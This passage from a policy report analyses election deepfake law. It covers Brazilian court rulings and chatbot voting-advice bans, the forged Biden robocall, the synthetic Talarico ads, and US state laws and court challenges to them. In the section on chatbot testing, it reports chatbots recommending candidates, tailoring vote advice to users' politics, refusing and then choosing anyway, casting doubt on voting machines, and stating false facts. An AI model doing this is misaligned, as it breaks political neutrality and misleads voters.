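But the paragraph forbids deepfakes that help or harm a candidacy, and a video asking a party to embrace its presidential candidate plainly helps his candidacy. Another 2024 article extends the AI rules, where applicable, to political content published outside the official campaign period. If deepfakes break the rules only when they are propaganda, that article adds little to the rules on deepfakes. Under the 2024 resolution, a request for votes can also be explicit without the words "vote for" if other expressions convey the same thing. "Welcome my son with open arms" could be such an expression,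 at least to people watching the stream at home.

The three dissenters, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha, held that the manipulation mattered whether or not the avatar had asked for votes. Their reading fits the purpose of the rules better. A party convention is an event for members, but the party also wants the whole country to watch. Under the ruling, a party can show a realistic avatar there and reach everyone else through the stream and the evening news. The ruling limits this loophole a little by requiring courts to consider the content, language, audience and context in each case. A campaign that later edited the same video into an advertisement could not use the convention as a defense.

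### What the definition leaves out

The requirement of realism is new. The TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), decided in May, concerned a social media post from the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza that had altered a person's image and voice. The regional court had required proof that the post could mislead voters, but the TSE overruled it, holding that the ban was "objective" and needed no such proof. Four months later, the test became whether content is realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording, which is close to asking whether it could mislead. Villas Bôas Cueva, who wrote the May opinion, was on the losing side in September.

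The change protects cartoons and crude satire, which the 2024 wording could have applied to because it covers even fictional people. AI Mark's cartoon face would probably not count as a deepfake now. But realism is a matter of degree, and a clip that looks fake on a large screen may look real on a cheap phone. The definition also leaves unclear whether a realistic clip still counts as a deepfake if it carries a notice that it is simulated. The Bolsonaro avatar announced that it was a simulation, but the announcement did not make its face and voice less realistic.

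The largest gap in the rules is imitation in text alone. The ban applies only to audio and video, although the new definition used to interpret it mentions a person's "expression" as well as their image and voice, which might seem to include writing. A test of whether content looks like a genuine recording also makes little sense for text. The labelling rule covers only images and sounds.

Suppose a volunteer uses a persona-aligned model to write fifty comments in the style of a Brazilian senator and posts them under the senator's name. If nobody can converse with the model, the ban on simulated conversation does not apply. That leaves the 2024 ban on fabricated content that spreads "notoriously untrue" or decontextualised facts and could damage the election. This ban would work against a comment in which the senator admits to a crime, but less well against a plausible comment that misstates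 her view on fuel tax, because few people would know it was false. The British experiment suggests that many readers would accept such a comment.

If the comments state her views correctly, none of these AI rules clearly applies until the blackout begins. The blackout covers AI content that uses a public figure's "expression" and does not specify a format, so it may also protect her against written imitations for those few days. Brazilian laws on false identity might help her at other times.

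| If Senator Brandt stood in Brazil | Probable result under the rules |
|---|---|
| She publishes a press release that a model wrote and she approved | Allowed without a label |
| Her campaign runs a realistic video of her cloned face, with her consent and a label | Banned |
| Her website has a chatbot that answers as "Ilse" | Banned |
| Her website has a labelled "campaign assistant" that refers to her as "she" | Allowed |
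| A rival posts an invented written quotation from her | Banned only if it spreads notoriously false or decontextualised facts that could damage the election |

The two chatbots in the table could run on the same model and make the same false promise of free trains. The Brazilian rules reduce the risk that voters think they are talking to Brandt, but not the risk of misattributed positions.

### Orders before the vote

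On 14 August 2026, the TSE unanimously confirmed an injunction that Mendonça had granted in part over an AI video posted on Instagram by Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy. The PL had complained that the video attacked Flávio Bolsonaro before the campaign had officially begun and lacked the required label. The party was using the AI rules against an opponent while defending its own avatar as an internal matter. These positions are compatible if a public Instagram post counts as propaganda and a convention video does not, but a voter who saw both on a phone would hardly notice the difference.

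Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the September ruling could affect more than 50 other cases, some about videos that simulated political support or showed nonexistent polls. The court settled the meaning of "deepfake" about a month before the first round on 4 October. Until the ruling, campaigns did not know whether the strict approach of the May judgment would last.

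Speed is a problem for any court-based system. The TSE ruled on the Fortaleza post about a year and a half after the election in which it was published. The fine may deter future campaigns, but it came too late to affect the mayoral race. This delay is an argument for the duty on platforms to remove illegal content without waiting for a final judgment. But that duty also gives platforms a strong incentive to remove lawful satire, because they are liable for what they leave up.

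### Did chatbots stop giving voting advice?

The ban on voting advice was easier to test than the deepfake rules, because anyone could ask a chatbot whom to vote for. A few weeks after the court approved the ban, AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* asked chatbots who the best candidates for 2026 would be, and ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all ranked candidates. ChatGPT offered an "honest conclusion" that the "technically" best options were two governors, Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema.

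The most systematic project is *Boca de IA* (2026), by ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro. Its name plays on *boca de urna*, the Portuguese term for canvassing voters at the polling station. ITS Rio asked seven systems (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Claude) about the elections for president and for governor in five states. It checked whether the answers ranked candidates or contained invented facts, and how good their sources were. It ran the first round of tests in March, before the new resolution applied, and the second in May, about two months after it took effect.

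This design allows a before-and-after comparison, which a single newspaper test cannot provide. However, it cannot isolate the effect of the rule, because companies updated their models and the field of candidates changed during the same two months. Federal prosecutors have the second report on file, so the results may also serve as evidence.

Between 24 June and 1 July, the campaign group Ekō tested how information about a voter affects chatbots' answers. It created profiles of three Brazilian voters with different politics and put the same 25 questions to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI. According to Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026), the chatbots usually recommended a vote that matched the profile. Grok told the conservative that voting for Lula made no sense for someone like them, and suggested Lula to the progressive. Meta AI also wrongly stated that Jair Bolsonaro was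 neither convicted nor in custody.

A chatbot that matches candidates to a voter's stated views does roughly what a voting advice application does, and some voters would find it useful. The Brazilian rule forbids this matching even when the voter requests it. The Dutch tests of 2025 give some reason for this strictness, since the chatbots repeatedly directed voters to the same two parties. But the rule makes no exception for a tool that matches well, shows its sources and treats every party alike.

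Later tests had mixed results. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) reported on a study of 18,360 answers from 1,679 conversations, which found that AI tools were still suggesting candidates in September. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) found that chatbots first refused to choose and then chose anyway. The chatbots got most facts about the election right but still cast doubt on Brazil's voting machines. The electoral court saw little reason to worry.

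In the last days before the first round, researchers at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) found no cases of AI models recommending a candidate. But *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reports that when an answer named both Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, it named Lula first 98.7% of the time. The article cautions that this is not a sign of political preference. Alphabetical order cannot explain it, since both "Flávio" and "Bolsonaro" come before "Lula", but a model might begin with the sitting president.

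The tests are not directly comparable. A chatbot that refuses a direct question may answer it after ten more messages, or after the user describes their politics. Companies may also have made their systems stricter as the vote approached. The FGV result is encouraging about direct questions, but it does not refute the evidence from longer conversations, which are closer to how an undecided voter would use a chatbot.

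The rule is hard to apply to a list of candidates, because the resolution forbids companies to "prioritise" a candidate, directly or indirectly, and any list puts one name first. If a company shuffled the names at random, no candidate would benefit overall, but each voter would still see one name before the others. The resolution does not specify whether random ordering would comply.

Nascimento argues in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* (2026) that Brazil already has the rule it needs but lacks public tests of whether chatbots obey it. The 2026 resolution requires internet companies to file compliance plans with measurable indicators. OpenAI submitted its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) on 16 August, with a public part and a restricted part that only the court can use. A company's own indicators cannot replace outside tests, particularly if part of the plan is secret. The court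 could publish a fixed set of questions and conversations before each election, have an independent body run them every week, and name the companies whose chatbots fail. Companies might train their models to pass those questions, so the testers would need to keep some unpublished.

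## The forged Biden phone call in New Hampshire

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in a clone of President Joe Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. Biden had not given permission, and the call did not disclose that the voice was simulated, unlike the Bolsonaro avatar, which his own party made and which introduced itself as a simulation. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was behind the call, but a jury acquitted him of every charge. A federal regulator and a federal court each ordered him to pay, and he has refused.

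### How Kramer made the call

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, reconstructed the operation from emails, payments and call records. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer first approached a calling company, Voice Broadcasting, on Friday 19 January, the day OpenAI cut off Dean.Bot. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made the recording with software from ElevenLabs and sent it back 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 on Kramer's behalf.

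Kramer wrote the words himself, so AI supplied only the voice. The voice said Republicans were pushing Democrats and nonpartisan voters to take part in the Republican primary, and called this "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's. It continued, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." In fact, people who vote in a primary can vote again in November.

The message also misrepresented what Biden's supporters wanted. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the primary calendar, and Biden had kept his name off the state's ballot. Local Democrats were asking voters to write in his name. Someone who had followed this dispute could easily have believed that Biden wanted people to skip the vote.

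Kramer spoofed the caller ID so that recipients' phones displayed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party and the treasurer of the write-in group. He found her number in campaign finance filings. He told investigators that people are more likely to answer a call from their own state. With his permission, Voice Broadcasting added a last sentence, in a different voice, that told people to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls.

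The company had started 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening, two days before the primary. Fewer people probably heard the whole message, since some calls will have reached answering machines or people who hung up. Sullivan was at dinner when strangers began calling her back, and she spent that evening and the next day correcting the false information.

Kramer has always said that he wanted to warn the country about AI. Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that he told the jury it was going to be "my one good deed this year". He also said he had picked Sullivan knowing that she would alert the authorities and the media, which gives his claim some support. But the morning after the calls, he sent the magician a news story about them with the message "shhhhhhh", and he admitted his role only after the magician had gone public a month later. Even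 if his warning was sincere, it depended on deceiving voters first.

Kramer had also worked for Biden's challenger, Dean Phillips, to get him on the ballot in two other states. Both Kramer and the Phillips campaign said the campaign knew nothing about the calls.

### What each law required

| Law | What the accuser had to show | Result for Kramer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in Caller ID Act (federal) | He knowingly caused phones to display a misleading number, intending to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value | FCC penalty of $6 million, September 2024 |
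| Voter suppression (state, felony) | He knowingly tried to deter someone from voting on fraudulent, deceptive, misleading or spurious grounds | Acquittal on 11 counts, June 2025 |
| Candidate impersonation (state, misdemeanor) | He placed a phone call in which he falsely represented himself as a candidate for office | Acquittal on 11 counts, June 2025 |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act (federal) | He was responsible for calls that used an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipients' consent | Civil judgment, November 2025 |
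| Rules on political calls (state) | The recording did not identify its sponsor, and he knowingly misrepresented where the call came from | Civil judgment, November 2025 |
| Voting Rights Act (federal) | He tried to intimidate, threaten or coerce people out of voting | Civil judgment, November 2025 |

On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's limits on an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. The ruling confirmed that callers who use cloned voices generally need the recipient's consent, but it did not ban such voices. It made little difference to Kramer's message, which was already covered as a recording. It matters more for a system that composes and speaks its replies live.

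This law requires the consent of the person who answers the call, not the person whose voice the caller cloned. Even if Senator Brandt approved every word of a call in her own cloned voice, her campaign would break the law by sending it to mobile phones without the recipients' permission.

The $6 million penalty rests on the Truth in Caller ID Act, which concerns the displayed number. The law would not have applied if Kramer had called from his own number, however convincing the cloned voice. The FCC holds that the Act requires only the intent to deceive, whereas in ordinary fraud cases a victim must have relied on the false statement. The agency therefore did not have to find anyone who had believed the call, and it used the cloned voice as evidence of Kramer's intent. To set the amount, it checked 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was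 deliberate, harmful and egregious.

The FCC also pursued Lingo Telecom, which had carried calls onto the telephone network. According to Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024), Lingo labelled the calls as legitimate despite the false number. The agency proposed a $2 million fine. In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers and their numbers more carefully.

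### Why the jury may have acquitted him

The New Hampshire Department of Justice announced 13 counts of each state crime in *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024), based on 13 residents who received the call. Eleven counts of each crime went to trial in June 2025. Each felony count carried up to seven years in prison.

The voter suppression law covers attempts, so prosecutors did not need to show that anyone had stayed home. Kramer argued that the law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, making it a meaningless straw poll. The state tried to keep this argument out of the trial. The Associated Press' *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025) reports that the judge allowed it because Kramer's understanding of the party's decisions was relevant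 to his intent. She agreed to tell jurors that the state had lawfully held a primary, but they were free to reject this.

On impersonation, the defence relied on the wording of the statute, arguing that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. Ramer writes in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that jurors "apparently agreed". The verdict did not include reasons, and the jurors may instead have doubted what Kramer intended.

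The statute also fit the case poorly because it applies to a person who "places a telephone call" and claims to be a candidate during it, but Kramer neither dialled the numbers nor spoke. Prosecutors had to argue that he was legally accountable for what others did on his instructions.

Other states should be wary of relying on laws like this one. A ban on impersonating candidates may not protect a president who stays off the ballot or a retired leader whose endorsement still matters. It would not cover a chatbot that speaks as the Meadow Party, because a party is not a candidate. A ban limited to phone calls also does not cover typed messages.

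New Hampshire already had a more suitable law. It forbids knowingly misrepresenting the origin of a call that contains any information about any candidate or party. Kramer's recording mentioned Donald Trump and the Democrats, so Biden's status should not have mattered. Kramer lost the civil claim under this law, but he did not appear in court to contest it.

### An acquittal and a penalty for the same call

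The acquittal means prosecutors did not prove two particular crimes beyond reasonable doubt. The FCC had issued its order nine months earlier, without needing a jury, under a law that does not depend on whether Biden was a candidate or whether the primary counted. Kramer confirmed he had received the FCC's notice but offered no defence.

However, the penalty is weaker than it looks. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system of penalties by eight votes to one because the agency's orders do not bind anyone to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a person who receives an order can ignore it. Unpaid penalties earn no interest. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury, which gives no weight to the FCC's findings.

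The government therefore has until September 2029 to sue Kramer, and he would be entitled to another jury. That jury would consider the false phone number, on which the evidence against him is much stronger. But the Justice Department may never bring the case. It actively pursued only two of the nine robocall penalties that the FCC referred to it between January 2018 and November 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026).

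Three voters who had received the call brought the civil case with the League of Women Voters, which encourages people to vote. Kramer never appeared, so the court treated their factual claims as true. The magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) explains that Kramer's acquittal did not block the civil claims, which fell under different laws and needed only to be more likely true than not. The judge recommended $2,500 for each voter, tripled to $7,500 because Kramer had acted deliberately.

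The court entered judgment on 21 November 2025, awarding damages and a permanent injunction. The recommended injunction would forbid Kramer to send automated election calls anywhere in the country that use a convincing recording of someone saying things they never said, without that person's consent. Kramer said he would not pay the $22,500, and told reporters by email that he had not responded to the lawsuit "because I was already acquitted on 22 counts" (Insurance Journal (2025)).

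The judgment against Kramer is a weak precedent because nobody contested it, and a defendant who came to court with a good lawyer might do better. The finding under the Voting Rights Act is the most open to challenge, because the script misleads voters but contains no obvious threat. The magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under that part of the Act, and other courts disagree about this.

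### Did the call change turnout?

The official records contain no evidence that the call kept anyone from voting. The FCC's case and the criminal charges depended on what Kramer intended or attempted, so neither required measuring the call's effect. The three voters who sued had all recognised the call as a fake, and they all voted. They are unlikely to be typical, since someone who believed the message would have had less reason to sue. Biden won the primary on write-in votes, but the call could still have kept some people at home.

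Researchers might still be able to estimate the effect. Kramer supplied a list of people who, judging by its file name, had voted in the 2020 Democratic primary. He had asked for about 25,000 calls, and the company started fewer than 10,000. If the list had about 25,000 names and the company dialled them in no particular order, researchers could use voting records to compare the turnout of the people it called with that of the rest. With groups of this size, they could probably detect a drop of about two percentage points, but they could easily miss a drop of one point, which would mean about 96 lost votes.

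### The telephone rules in late 2026

The rules that applied to Kramer's call remain largely in place. Callers need prior consent to use an artificial or recorded voice on a call to a mobile phone, and recorded calls must identify the caller. Spoofing a number with intent to defraud or cause harm is illegal for calls and texts. FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order for the agency's 30 September meeting, would change how people withdraw consent but would not remove the need for it.

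Landlines have looser rules. The Congressional Research Service states that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not restrict recorded calls to landlines unless they contain advertising. This is hard to reconcile with the judgment against Kramer, which is based on the Act's rule for residential lines. That rule allows exemptions, and one might have helped Kramer if he had appeared in court to claim it.

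Federal law also does not generally require callers to disclose that a voice is AI-generated. The FCC proposed this requirement in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) but does not seem to have adopted it, and a bill with a similar aim was still before Congress in May 2026. About half the states had passed laws on deepfakes in campaigns by mid-2025, though such laws can conflict with free speech.

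The federal rules on robocalls do not cover a chatbot conversation typed on a website. The FCC defines a robocall as a call or text sent with an autodialer, or a call that uses an artificial or prerecorded voice. An autodialer is equipment that stores or produces phone numbers with a random or sequential number generator and then dials them, so texts that a person sends individually do not count. The limits on artificial voices apply to the caller, so they would not stop a voter from phoning a service like Anno's.

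A forger who texted voters as Senator Brandt from a number disguised as her office's could still face the same kind of penalty as Kramer. If the forger instead put a fake Brandt chatbot on a website and had it tell voters to save their votes for November, neither the telephone rules nor New Hampshire's law on candidate impersonation would apply. The state's voter suppression law could apply, because it does not mention telephones, but prosecutors would again have to convince a jury that the forger meant to keep people from voting.

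## The synthetic James Talarico and US advertising law

On 11 March 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, released an online advertisement featuring an AI-generated James Talarico, a Texas state representative and the Democratic nominee for the Senate. In it, the synthetic Talarico reads out posts that the real one wrote on Twitter years earlier. Steve Kramer hid his part in the forged Biden call, but the NRSC put its logo on this advertisement, which is one of the best-known political deepfakes of 2026.

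Dale reports in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that the advertisement lasts 85 seconds. Most of Talarico's posts in it date from 2021 and concern transgender issues, race and religion. Between posts, the synthetic Talarico praises his own writing with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching". After a post calling radicalised white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat, it says "So true. So true", according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Dale found no evidence that Talarico ever made any of these remarks.

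The words "AI GENERATED" appear in the bottom right corner, above the committee's logo, for about three seconds near the start. They then become smaller and fainter for more than a minute, and return to the larger size for the last five seconds. The more legible version is on screen for about 8 of the video's 85 seconds. A narrator also calls the video a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and end. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at Berkeley, told Dale that he did not notice the label when he first watched.

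A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale, "These are Talarico's real words", and said the committee had only visualised them, within legal and ethical limits. The source had no comment on the added praise.

### Real words and invented ones

The defence is right about the posts. Campaigns have long quoted their opponents, and voters have a legitimate interest in what a Senate candidate wrote five years ago. Few people would have objected if an actor had read the same posts over a photograph of Talarico.

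But the video also shows Talarico smiling and saying "So true", which suggests to voters that he is proud now of a post that is only evidence of what he thought in 2021. He may well be, since his campaign did not disown the posts when it replied to Dale and Reuters, but the committee had no recording of him saying so and made one. Farid thinks even the accurate part of the video can deceive, because seeing a candidate read the posts "lands differently".

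Later advertisements were less faithful to the record. Tuquero (2026) checked several that the conservative group Citizens for Sanity released in June. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes an advertisement against Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro.

| Advertisement | What the synthetic politician says or does | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| NRSC, March | Talarico reads his posts and praises them | The posts are real and the praise is invented |
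| Citizens for Sanity, June | Talarico rolls out a mat at the border that reads "Everybody is welcome" | He wanted a welcome mat "and a lock on the door" |
| Citizens for Sanity, June | Talarico sings about "changing the gender of all your offspring" | He said that month that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors |
| Stacy Garrity's campaign, October | Shapiro says he fast-tracked data centres after the industry gave him $5 million | The campaign put the quotation in his mouth |

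The border advertisement shows that an advertisement can use a candidate's real words and still mislead. It takes something Talarico said and reverses the meaning by leaving out half the sentence. A dishonest editor could do the same with genuine footage, but only with footage that already existed.

A radio advertisement in Massachusetts imitated the state's governor, Maura Healey. Tuquero cites a WBUR report from February 2026 that describes a Republican candidate for governor using an AI-assisted advertisement in an "unregulated landscape". Radio listeners have fewer ways than viewers to recognize an imitation. Farid spotted a slight mismatch between the synthetic Talarico's voice and his lips, which listeners could not check. A notice on radio also has to be read aloud, so a driver who tunes in halfway through may miss it. Suspicious viewers can look up Talarico's posts, but if an imitation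 of Healey speaks sentences written for the advertisement, listeners have no original to find.

### What the state laws cover

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Reuters in March 2026 that 28 states had passed laws on AI in political advertising. By October, Solender put the number at 31. Four of these states prohibit certain deepfakes, and the other 27 require some form of disclosure.

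The laws counted in these totals offer limited protection. Many apply only to campaigns, so they do not cover a supporter who makes and posts a deepfake. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) adds that many take effect only 60 or 90 days before an election, and that many require an intention to harm a candidate. Laws that require this intention would not cover a flattering deepfake, such as a false endorsement. In Georgia, a Republican group ran synthetic videos of Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments and included no notice, because state law did not require one.

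Four laws give an idea of the range.

| Law | What it restricts | When it applies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (2019) | Deepfake videos made to deceive, and to hurt a candidate or influence the result | 30 days before an election | In force |
| Minnesota (2023) | Realistic deepfakes made without the person's consent to hurt a candidate or influence the result | 90 days before an election, in the 2023 text | In force, with challenges in court |
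| California's AB 2839 (2024) | Deceptive audio or video likely to harm a candidate, with labels required for satire | 120 days before an election, and in some cases 60 days after | Struck down |
| Montana (2025) | Negative advertisements with AI-generated content and no disclaimer | 60 days | A judge found it likely unconstitutional |

Texas law allows a jail sentence of up to a year, but it did not apply to the NRSC's advertisement in March because the ban covers only the 30 days before an election. The committee released the video 76 days before the Republican primary runoff and 237 days before the general election. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that by the time the ban begins, "a lot of the damage is already going to have been done".

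If the committee had released the same video in late October, a prosecutor would still have had to prove that the committee meant to deceive. The defence could cite the label, although the prosecution could argue that it was too small. The invented praise would be the strongest evidence of deception, since the committee cannot call it a quotation. It is unclear whether leaving a March video online through October counts as publishing it during the final 30 days before the election.

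Suppose instead that Talarico had been running in Minnesota on the same election calendar. The video appeared within 90 days of a Republican runoff, but he was not on that ballot, so a court would have to decide whether that runoff counted. By August, anyone still spreading the video would have been within 90 days of the general election. Talarico had not consented, and the committee knew the video was synthetic and plainly wanted to affect the race. The remaining question would be whether a small label makes a realistic video lawful, which the Minnesota case described below leaves open.

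Exemptions for satire complicate this further. The NRSC's March video quotes Talarico accurately for most of its length, but it looks like a man talking to a camera and would have trouble qualifying as satire. The June video, which shows him in a dress singing a parody of "My Favorite Things", would qualify much more easily, even though the song misstates his position on treatment for minors. Laws based on whether a video looks real can therefore restrict the more accurate advertisement. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that many people mistake parody for real content because they are busy and scrolling quickly.

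In 2025, the Texas House passed a bill requiring disclosure in political advertisements that use AI, but it stalled in the state Senate. Talarico says he tried to ban deepfakes of candidates when he was a member of the legislature.

### California's law in court

The most important challenges began with a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, posted on 26 July 2024 by Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan". In it, a clone of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued the day Newsom signed them.

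AB 2839 banned "materially deceptive" audio and video, meaning content that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. Satire was lawful only with a label. Candidates could also publish labelled deepfakes of themselves, which would be illegal in a Brazilian campaign even with the candidate's authorisation. Anyone who received prohibited content could sue over it.

California argued that deepfakes mislead voters and spread too fast for the state to correct, and that the law did not restrict parody, because parody is not presented as authentic. Kohls and the other plaintiffs, including the satirical website The Babylon Bee, argued that the law punished political speech because of its content and forced comedians to repeat wording written by the government. Judge John Mendez agreed with the plaintiffs and struck the law down on 29 August 2025.

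Judge Mendez's opinion in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, applies strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free speech law. A state must show that it has a compelling interest and that it has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it. California met the first requirement because Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, citing the forged Biden call as an example.

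The law failed the second half of the test for several reasons. It punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one, which Mendez treated as viewpoint discrimination. It let almost anyone sue, even someone the video had not harmed. The required label was so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". California had also weakened its claim that parody was safe by telling the court in 2024 that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real.

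Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive. A state could ban false statements about when, where or how to vote, or speech that actually interferes with voting. It could also let only candidates who were harmed sue. The first suggestion would cover Kramer's call but not the synthetic Talarico, who says nothing about voting procedure.

Talarico might sue for defamation, which Mendez listed among the existing remedies. But a politician must prove that the speaker knew a damaging statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and a court might not find it damaging to show Talarico liking his own posts. The ruling therefore leaves campaigns free to invent a politician's attitudes, and sometimes his policies, as long as they avoid lies that existing law already punishes.

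The other California law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to block deceptive election content. Mendez struck it down too, in August 2025. According to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, he found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed, and both sides had filed their main arguments by March 2026.

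### Minnesota's law survives for now

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted his Harris video. On 9 February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to block the law while the case continues. The court did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment.

The court held that Kohls could not challenge Minnesota's political deepfake ban because the ban does not cover his video, whose title includes the word "parody". Franson could sue, but she had waited 16 months to ask for an urgent order, which weakened her claim of urgency (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)).

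Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents Kohls, petitioned the full court to rehear the case, objecting to the ruling that his video was legal. It argued that the word "parody" appears only in the title and not in the video. The law's test is how realistic a deepfake is, with no exception for an accompanying notice. The objection matters in practice because people often copy a video without its title. Mendez had found that Kohls's videos fell within California's law because viewers had mistaken them for real. Courts have thus reached opposite conclusions about whether the same sort of joke counts as a prohibited deepfake, though the two laws are worded differently.

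X, Elon Musk's social media company, brought its own case against Minnesota, arguing that the law is vague and overbroad and interferes with a platform's right to decide what it publishes. The judge rejected its Section 230 claim on procedural grounds, because X had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes to influence an election (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution.

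When a court reaches the free speech question, Minnesota will be better placed than California to argue that its law doesn't discriminate by viewpoint, because the law covers any deepfake meant to influence an election result, whether it flatters a candidate or attacks one. But the law imposes criminal penalties, and its text has no exception for satire. It also bans deepfakes where a label might have been enough, so a judge who followed Mendez would probably strike it down.

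### A disclosure law also loses

Montana's experience suggests that requiring only a label does not protect a state from legal challenge. Its 2025 law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content. Dan Bartel, a former state senator, sent mailers with altered photographs of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons. Opponents filed complaints under the law, and he sued.

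Montana's election regulator conceded the day before the August 2026 hearing that the mailers were protected satire, according to Bartel's lawyers (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*). Judge Susan Watters still considered the law, and in September she ruled for the political committee accused of breaking it, finding that the law was likely unconstitutional (MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026)). Another federal judge had struck down Hawaii's deepfake law in January because it discriminated by content and speaker.

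None of these rulings invalidates disclosure laws nationwide. Montana's law applied only to negative advertisements, which leaves it open to the objection that defeated California's law. A rule requiring a short notice on every realistic deepfake of a candidate, friendly or hostile, would be easier to defend. Mendez's reasoning would still threaten such a rule when applied to satire, because he applied strict scrutiny to compelled labels as well as bans.

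### The federal ban on misrepresentation

No federal law specifically regulates AI in political advertisements. The closest rule dates from the 1970s and bars candidates for federal office, their employees and their agents from fraudulently claiming to speak or act for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party. A separate provision forbids anyone from posing as a candidate or party to raise money.

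In 2023 Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces this law, to write a rule stating that the ban covers deceptive deepfakes of opponents. The FEC declined in September 2024. It instead issued an interpretation that the ban applies to misrepresentation whether or not it is made with AI. In spring 2025 the FEC lost the quorum it needs to act on complaints.

The interpretation does not settle whether the ban covers a campaign advertisement that makes a synthetic opponent speak. On a broad reading it does, because the campaign is falsely speaking for the opponent. On a narrow reading, the ban concerns who is behind a message, so an advertisement that names its sponsor complies even if it invents the opponent's words. The narrow reading fits the text better, and it would allow the Talarico video, which carried the NRSC's logo. The ban might not apply to the NRSC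 at all, because the NRSC is a party committee and not a candidate.

The ban fits a deceptive chatbot much better. If a rival's campaign published a persona-aligned model that answered voters as Senator Brandt and hid who ran it, the campaign would be pretending to speak for another candidate, and it would not matter that the answers were text rather than video. But the ban would not cover a volunteer acting alone or someone running for governor, because it applies only to federal candidates and the people who work for them.

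Federal agencies and politicians have tried both to regulate AI and to stop states from regulating it. In July 2024 the FCC proposed that radio and television stations disclose AI-generated content in political advertisements. The proposal, which would have covered the Healey imitation, had not become a rule by March 2026. In Congress, some Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the measure from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order cannot itself repeal those laws. So far, satirists, a politician and a social media company have done far more than the federal government to weaken the deepfake laws.

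### Do labels work?

Most states rely on labels, so it matters whether viewers notice them and what they do next. The evidence is thin and partly contradictory.

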